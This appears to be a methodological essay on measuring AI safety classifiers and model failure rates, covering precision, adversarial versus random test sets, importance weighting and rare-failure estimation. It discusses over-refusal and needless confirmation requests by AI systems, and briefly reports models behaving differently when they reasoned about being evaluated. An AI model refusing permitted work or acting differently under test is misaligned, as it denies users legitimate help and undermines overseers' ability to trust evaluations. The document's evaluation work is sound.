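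Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models for dangerous content. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that they increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and a year later it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version. If a detector with those false-alarm rates caught 95% of attacks and one request in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be 20% at the first rate and 66% at the second.

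A detector with a low overall rate of false alarms can still work badly for some users. Suppose that 2% of requests concern medicine or computer security, and that the detector flags 40% of those when they are harmless but only 0.2% of everything else. The overall rate of false alarms is about 1%, but nurses and security staff would find the system almost unusable. A random sample of traffic would contain few such requests, so testers also need a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. As with any hard test, the error rate on that set doesn't apply to ordinary use.

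The GPT-6 Astra card partly follows this approach. OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, especially on sensitive or easily misread topics, and reports that Astra improved on both. So Astra didn't become safer on those tests merely by refusing more, but the plot doesn't show what share of ordinary requests Astra refuses.

Asking the user for permission has a similar drawback, since some of the interruptions are unnecessary. In OpenAI's tests of office tasks, which it designed to invite mistakes, instructions about when to ask for confirmation reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The published results don't include the number of unnecessary interruptions, which would help show whether the instructions are still worthwhile for Astra, the safer model. That kind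 of figure can come from production traffic, where Williams and colleagues found that needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 17.6 with GPT-5.4.

False alarms matter less if a flag only triggers a slower second check. Suppose the second check flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless requests that reach it, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. In the example, it would flag 855 of the 950 attacks and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless requests. Precision would rise from under 9% to 81%, but the system would miss another 95 attacks. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because harmless requests that trigger one detector will often trigger the next.

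The two rates also go out of date for different reasons. The false-alarm rate changes when ordinary users start asking for different things, and a fresh random sample of traffic will reveal the change. The detection rate can fall as soon as attackers learn what the detector blocks, even if ordinary traffic stays the same, and the drop can be measured only with new attacks aimed at the current detector.

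## How to build, weight and report a test on both distributions

A standard test set, sampled at random from use, and a set of hard cases measure different failure rates, so a team that wants to know both needs to build both sets and report a score for each. It should draw the standard set first, so that no model's mistakes influence what goes into it.

### Drawing the standard sample

The team first defines the population of use by writing down whose requests it covers, over what period, and in what unit. The definition needs to be precise enough to sample from, such as "questions that customers typed into the shop's assistant between June and August" rather than "customer questions". The unit matters because the same failures give different rates per reply and per conversation. If one conversation in 100 contains a single bad reply and conversations average ten replies, the failure rate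 is 1% per conversation and 0.1% per reply.

Kaur found a published result that gives the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users because responses are what they receive. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't include how many of those 1,640 responses were harmful.

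Next, the team draws items at random from the complete record of use and notes which users and requests the record leaves out. The sample size determines how rare a failure the team can detect. If n independent items show no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. OpenAI uses the same calculation to show that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in its sample of 100,000 public conversations.

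Comparing two models takes more data than showing that one model's failure rate is low. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Running both models on the same items usually makes the comparison more precise, because failures they share cancel out. In the earlier example, model A failed on 100 of 1,000 items, model B on 150, and both on 60. The standard error of the five-point difference is 1.1 points if they answer the same items and 1.5 points if each answers its own random sample.

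### Building the adversarial set

The team should use several adversary models with different designs to select examples, and keep some of the models it wants to compare out of that process. Phang and colleagues found that filtering penalizes models built from the adversary's pretrained network, so keeping a model out also requires keeping out any others built from the same pretrained network.

If every available model has to serve as an adversary, the team can collect the same number of items with each one and record which adversary was used for each item. With five adversaries and 200 items from each, the team can compare any two models on the 600 items collected with the other three. If a model ranks much lower on the 200 items collected with it than on the rest, the selection probably lowered its score on those items.

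The team should also record every attempt, with its writer and result, so that it can calculate the fooling rate later.

A set of near-copies contains less information than its size suggests. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) points out that most methods search only for the single most dangerous environment, although a good test needs a variety of risky patterns. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, in which clusters of m similar prompts, whose results have a correlation of ρ within each cluster, reduce the effective sample size by a factor of

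1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the factor is 1.9, and the prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. This is an approximation, so Kaur recommends modelling the families directly when calculating an interval.

### Checking both sets the same way

Label errors are more common among the items a model appears to fail, so an unchecked adversarial set will usually have more of them than a standard set. If 1% of the standard labels and 10% of the adversarial labels were wrong, a perfect model would score 99% on the standard set and 90% on the adversarial set, and the gap would look like a weakness on hard cases.

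To avoid this, the team can shuffle the two sets together and put them through the blind audit described earlier, so that checkers see neither a model's answer nor the set an item came from. Otherwise, checkers may accept a model's fluent answer too easily, or look harder for faults if they know an item is supposed to be difficult. The team should apply the same rules to both sets for correcting items, removing them or marking them as contested.

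An automatic grader needs separate attention because the same grader can distort the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose it catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers. If it flags a share g of all answers, the true failure rate is

(g − f) / (s − f)

If s is 90% and f is 0.1%, a flag rate of 0.30% on the standard set corresponds to a true rate of 0.22%, and a flag rate of 20% on the adversarial set corresponds to a true rate of 22%. The flag rate is therefore about a third too high on the standard set and about a tenth too low on the adversarial set. The team can estimate s and f by having people grade random samples of flagged and unflagged answers without knowing which model wrote them.

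### Why a pooled score misleads

Suppose that 99% of requests are ordinary and a model fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and it fails on 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.30%

A test with equal numbers of ordinary and hard requests would show a failure rate of 10.05%, about 34 times as high.

Pooling can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model fails on 0.4% of ordinary requests and 10% of hard ones. Its failure rate on the half-and-half test is 5.2%, which makes it look far better than the first model. But in use it would fail on 0.50% of requests, about two-thirds more often than the first model.

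Someone might still reasonably prefer the rival because failures on hard requests do more damage, but they would have to judge how much more. At these rates, the rival does less total damage if a hard failure is more than about three times as damaging as an ordinary one. The half-and-half score treats each hard request as 99 times as important as an ordinary one, only because of how many of each the team put in the test.

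The team should report the two scores separately, each with its number of failures, number of items and 95% confidence interval. For example, it might report 12 failures in 5,000 standard items (0.24%, interval 0.12% to 0.42%) and 130 in 600 adversarial items (22%, interval about 18% to 25%). With the adversarial score, it should also report the names of the adversary models, the collection date and the rule for keeping items, since each affects the score.

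### Weighting the results back to ordinary use

Importance weighting can turn results from Q into an estimate for P. Let h(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Its failure rate in use is the average of h over P. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

E_P[h] = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = E_Q[w·h]

where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. With n independent draws from Q, the estimate is therefore

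ê = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)

On the half-and-half test, an ordinary request has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a hard request has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A test of 1,000 requests will produce, on average, 0.5 failures on ordinary requests and 100 on hard ones. The estimated failure rate is (0.5 × 1.98 + 100 × 0.02)/1,000, or 0.30%, which is correct.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(ê) = (E_Q[w²h] − e²)/n = (E_P[w·h] − e²)/n

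where e is the true failure rate in use. The second form shows which failures make the estimate unreliable: those with large weights, which are much more common in use than in the test. In the example, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, slightly better than the 0.17 points from a random sample of 1,000 requests.

That figure doesn't show that the estimate moves in large jumps. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 ordinary items will fail, in which case the estimate will be about 0.2%. Each ordinary failure adds another 0.2 points. A team that sees no ordinary failures shouldn't treat 0.2% as precise, because zero failures in 500 items is compatible with an ordinary failure rate of up to 0.6%.

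To estimate the overall failure rate most precisely with 1,000 items, the number from each group should be proportional to the group's share of use multiplied by √(r(1−r)), where r is its failure rate. Here that means about 887 ordinary items and 113 hard ones, instead of 500 of each, and gives a standard error of 0.11 points. But the standard error for the hard failure rate would be 3.8 points with 113 hard items, compared with 1.8 with 500, so the best split depends on which rate the team needs to estimate more precisely.

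The weights also depend on how common hard requests are, which the team has to estimate. If hard requests made up 0.5% of use instead of 1%, the overall failure rate would be 0.20%, and at 2% it would be 0.50%.

### When weighting can't repair the test

The estimate is unbiased only if Q includes every input the model can fail on in use. Adversarial filtering breaks this condition once the team tests a new model.

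Suppose the shop tests a new assistant on the 48 questions, out of 1,000, that its old assistant got wrong, and the new one fails on 12 of them. Dividing 12 by the original 1,000 gives a failure rate of 1.2%, but this is a minimum, because the new assistant may also fail on some of the 952 questions the old one answered correctly. Weighting can't account for those failures, because the filter removed all 952 questions from the test.

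The shop can fix this by testing 200 more questions, if it kept the original pool. It tests the new assistant on all 48 old failures and on a random 200 of the other 952 questions, and counts each failure among the 200 as 952/200 = 4.76 failures. If the assistant fails 12 of the 48 and two of the 200, its estimated failure rate is (12 + 2 × 4.76)/1,000, or 2.2%. The 248 questions then provide both a hard test and an estimate of ordinary performance, because every question in the original sample had a known chance of selection.

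Questions that people invent have no such known chance of being selected. A team can sometimes sort them into categories instead and weight each category by its measured share of real traffic. That corrects the mix of categories, but not the choice of questions within them. If staff were trying to fool the assistant, it might fail on 60% of their questions about foreign gift cards but on only 15% of the ones customers ask. Weighting the 60% by the true share of gift-card questions would then overstate those questions' contribution to the overall failure rate fourfold.

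### Searching for failures and still estimating the ordinary rate

Testers who control the sampling can search for failures and still know the weight of each case. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. Each run started from conditions x, such as the shape of the track, that the researchers could draw from a known distribution P. A run counted as a failure if the car hit a wall or the body fell.

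The agents rarely failed, so there were too few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues instead used data from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and failed more often in related ways. They trained a network to predict f(x), the chance of failure from starting conditions x. To estimate the failure rate of a finished agent, their method works as follows:

1. Draw starting conditions x from P.
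2. Keep them with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from the conditions that were kept, and count any failure as 1/√f(x).
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √f(x) over P, which is cheap to calculate because it requires no runs of the agent.

The square root comes from minimizing the variance. Because chance also affects whether a run fails, the variance depends on Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted f is never zero where failures are possible.

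| Task | Random runs | Guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Standing: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The numbers for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The numbers for estimating the failure rate are how many runs it takes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The search saved much more work in finding a failure than in estimating the rate, because one dangerous starting position is enough to find a failure, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

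Guided sampling also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent, but random testing couldn't rank 36 of them because they never failed. Guided sampling found failures in the weaker versions, which led the researchers to choose one that was more than three times as reliable.

Replaying old failures was less dependable. The researchers started the finished agents from the conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found new failures quickly, but it found none for one of the five standing agents or in the driving task, even though those agents could still fail. A fixed adversarial set collected against an older model could likewise miss a newer model's failures.

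If the predictor gives a low chance of failure to conditions that are in fact dangerous, the guided method will rarely test them, and a small test will usually understate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone.

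Engineers use similar methods to test automated vehicles, because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. The 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, combines natural traffic with adversarial behaviour by other vehicles. Such a test can still estimate the ordinary crash rate by weighting crashes. Suppose another driver takes one in 10,000 chances to cut in dangerously on real roads, but one in ten in the simulation. A crash that follows the cut-in then counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

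The test must also weight each moment when the driver could cut in but doesn't, by 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. These weights multiply over a journey, so after 50 altered moments in which nobody cuts in, a crash from some other cause would count as about 190 crashes. A few such journeys could dominate the estimate. The test therefore works best if it alters traffic only at the few moments when a dangerous move is most informative.

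*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* mentions an evaluation that was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulated tests in natural traffic, without losing accuracy.

### Choosing which items to label

Many teams have plenty of real inputs but can't afford to label them all. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing which ones to label. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each unlabelled item, and the method picks items at random with probabilities proportional to those predictions.

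Scoring the model on the picked items alone would overstate its error rate, since they are harder than average. Kossen and colleagues note that this bias is worse for overconfident models and does far more harm in testing than in training. They correct it by giving the m-th item picked the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1]

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels the team can afford, and qₘ is the probability with which the method picked that item. If every remaining item is equally likely, the weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first pick that was five times as likely as average gets a weight of 0.28, and one that was half as likely gets 1.90.

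The estimate is unbiased even with a poor surrogate, as long as every item has some chance of being selected, but a better surrogate makes it more precise. Kossen and colleagues recommend building the surrogate from a different family of models, or at least from several models like the tested one. If the tested model serves as its own surrogate, their predictions are always the same, so the surrogate will tend to miss the model's confident mistakes.

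Under their rule, an item with a 25% predicted chance of error is 25 times as likely to be picked as an item with a 1% predicted chance. The square-root rule of Uesato and colleagues would make it only five times as likely, which spreads the labels more widely and gives more protection if the 1% prediction is too low.

Active testing estimates the error rate on the pool it samples from. This estimate represents ordinary use only if the pool is a random sample of that use, and a small pool adds sampling error.

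### Whether OpenAI's LASER corrects for selection

OpenAI has developed a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) to make safety evaluation more efficient. It combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and take little compute to run, with reasoning models to identify "high-value data". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The name suggests that a classifier scores the embedded conversations, a reasoning model judges the most promising ones, and the classifier uses those judgements to choose the next batch.

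OpenAI's summary of LASER doesn't mention correcting for how the conversations were selected. Without that correction, the failure rate among the selected conversations would overstate how often users encounter these failures.

A method of this kind could also estimate the ordinary failure rate if the team sampled conversations that the classifier did not pick. Suppose a classifier picks 10,000 of a million randomly drawn conversations. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find failures in 300. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. The picked conversations then contain about 3,000 failures, or 0.3% of the million, whereas using the picked sample alone would give a rate of 30%. But with zero failures in 1,000, the unpicked conversations could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would double the total. Reading more of the unpicked conversations would reduce that uncertainty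 most.

Other methods measure failures that are rare among a model's answers to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often, and using importance sampling to estimate how likely the original model is to produce them. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for similar estimates. Pernice and Aranguri, in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, report needing one-thirtieth as many samples for the small model Qwen 3 4B by blending its predictions with those of a less safe variant.

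These methods estimate the risk for a given prompt. To estimate the failure rate in use, a team still has to average the results over a random sample of prompts from real use. Averaging over attack prompts instead would give a very precise estimate of the failure rate on Q.

In Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, importance sampling on the inputs worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than ordinary sampling. But extrapolation may be the only option when a failure is so rare that no search can find an example.

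### What zero failures can establish

A safety test often ends with no failures at all. Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, sets out what such a result supports. Setting the chance of no failures in n independent prompts, (1 − u)ⁿ, to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. For a test of 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%.

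Finding no failures is also weak evidence of improvement when failures are rare. Suppose an older model fails on 0.1% of such prompts and its developers hope a new model has halved that rate. Zero failures in 520 prompts would be 77% as likely at the old rate as at the new one, so the result should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether the model improved.

These calculations bound the failure rate on Q but not the rate on P. Kaur proves this by imagining a model that fails on a set of inputs A that is very rare in the test and very common in use. If A made up 0.1% of Q and 99% of P, the model would fail on nearly every request in use and still have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

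Nobody expects a real model to behave like that, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how P and Q are related. One sufficient assumption is that no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. By the importance-weighting formula, E_P[h] = E_Q[w·h], which is then at most c times E_Q[h]. If c is 10, zero failures in 520 prompts would bound the failure rate in ordinary use at 5.7%. If the test contains no ordinary requests, no finite c exists, so the test gives no bound.

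Kaur also measured how different attack tests are from ordinary requests by comparing two attack sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Prompts within the attack sets had an average similarity of 0.18 based on shared words and 0.19 based on meaning. Their similarity to the user queries was 0.057 and 0.055, respectively.

This supports the common-sense view that attack prompts differ from ordinary traffic, but the threefold gap is hard to interpret. User queries cover so many subjects that the prompts in any narrow set, such as questions about cooking, might be far more similar to each other than to user queries. By another of Kaur's measures, the two attack sets were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Kaur also points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely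 the tests resemble real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

### Reading the two scores together

When a team compares a new model with an old one, there are four possible patterns if both differences are clear.

| Standard set | Adversarial set | What the scores support | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The new model fails less in ordinary use and on the hard cases collected so far | A fresh search for failures, with equal effort against each model |
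| Better | Worse | It is better for ordinary use but weaker on these hard cases | Hard items that neither model, nor a close relative, helped to select |
| Worse | Better | It handles these hard cases better but has lost accuracy in ordinary use | Harmless or simple requests that resemble the hard cases |
| Worse | Worse | It is probably a worse model for this use | Both models again, with identical settings and a blind check of the grading |

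Improvement on both the standard and adversarial sets is good evidence for replacing the old model with the new one, but the new model may have weaknesses that the models used to collect the adversarial set did not. Evidence that attackers need much longer to find a failure in the new model than in the old one would support a broader claim of robustness. If they need less time, the improvement on the old hard cases was too narrow to support that claim.

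When the new model does better on the standard set and worse on the adversarial one, the team has to find out how common hard requests are in actual use. Suppose the new model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of hard ones, while the old model fails on 0.4% and 10%. The new model will fail less often overall if hard requests make up less than 2.9% of use. The team should also weight failures by the harm they do, since a bank may care more about one unauthorized payment than about hundreds of unhelpful replies. The adversarial result may be unfair to the new model if the items were selected because it failed them, so the team should check that it also does worse on other hard items before trying to fix the problem.

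A new model that does worse on the standard set and better on the adversarial one may have become too cautious, or may have learned to treat familiar features of the hard cases as warnings. Reading its new failures on the standard set will usually reveal this. OpenAI's safety results for hateful content had this pattern, but the traffic rates for the two models came from different periods. Running both models on the same sample of requests would show whether the model or its users had changed.

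If the new model does worse than the old one on both sets, the test setup may be the cause. For example, the new model may need a different prompt format, or the grader may give lower scores to its longer answers. If the new model still does worse after the team corrects the setup, there is little reason to use it unless it is cheaper or faster.

These comparisons also assume that models behave the same way in a test as in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how someone might be evaluating them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests exaggerated their failure rates. Even so, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production. A team with several past models can check whether the same is true of its own adversarial set by ranking the models on both the adversarial and standard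 sets. If the two rankings usually agree, the team can use the adversarial set to get an early indication of which version is better, and still use the standard set to estimate the failure rate.

Often one of the differences will be too small for the test to distinguish from zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equally good, so the team should decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy in ordinary use it would accept. If it would accept 0.1 percentage points, and one model fails where the other succeeds on about 0.4% of the items, it needs roughly 15,000 shared standard items to get a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.1 points. With 1,000 items, the interval would be about four times as wide, and the test could miss a loss larger than the team would accept.
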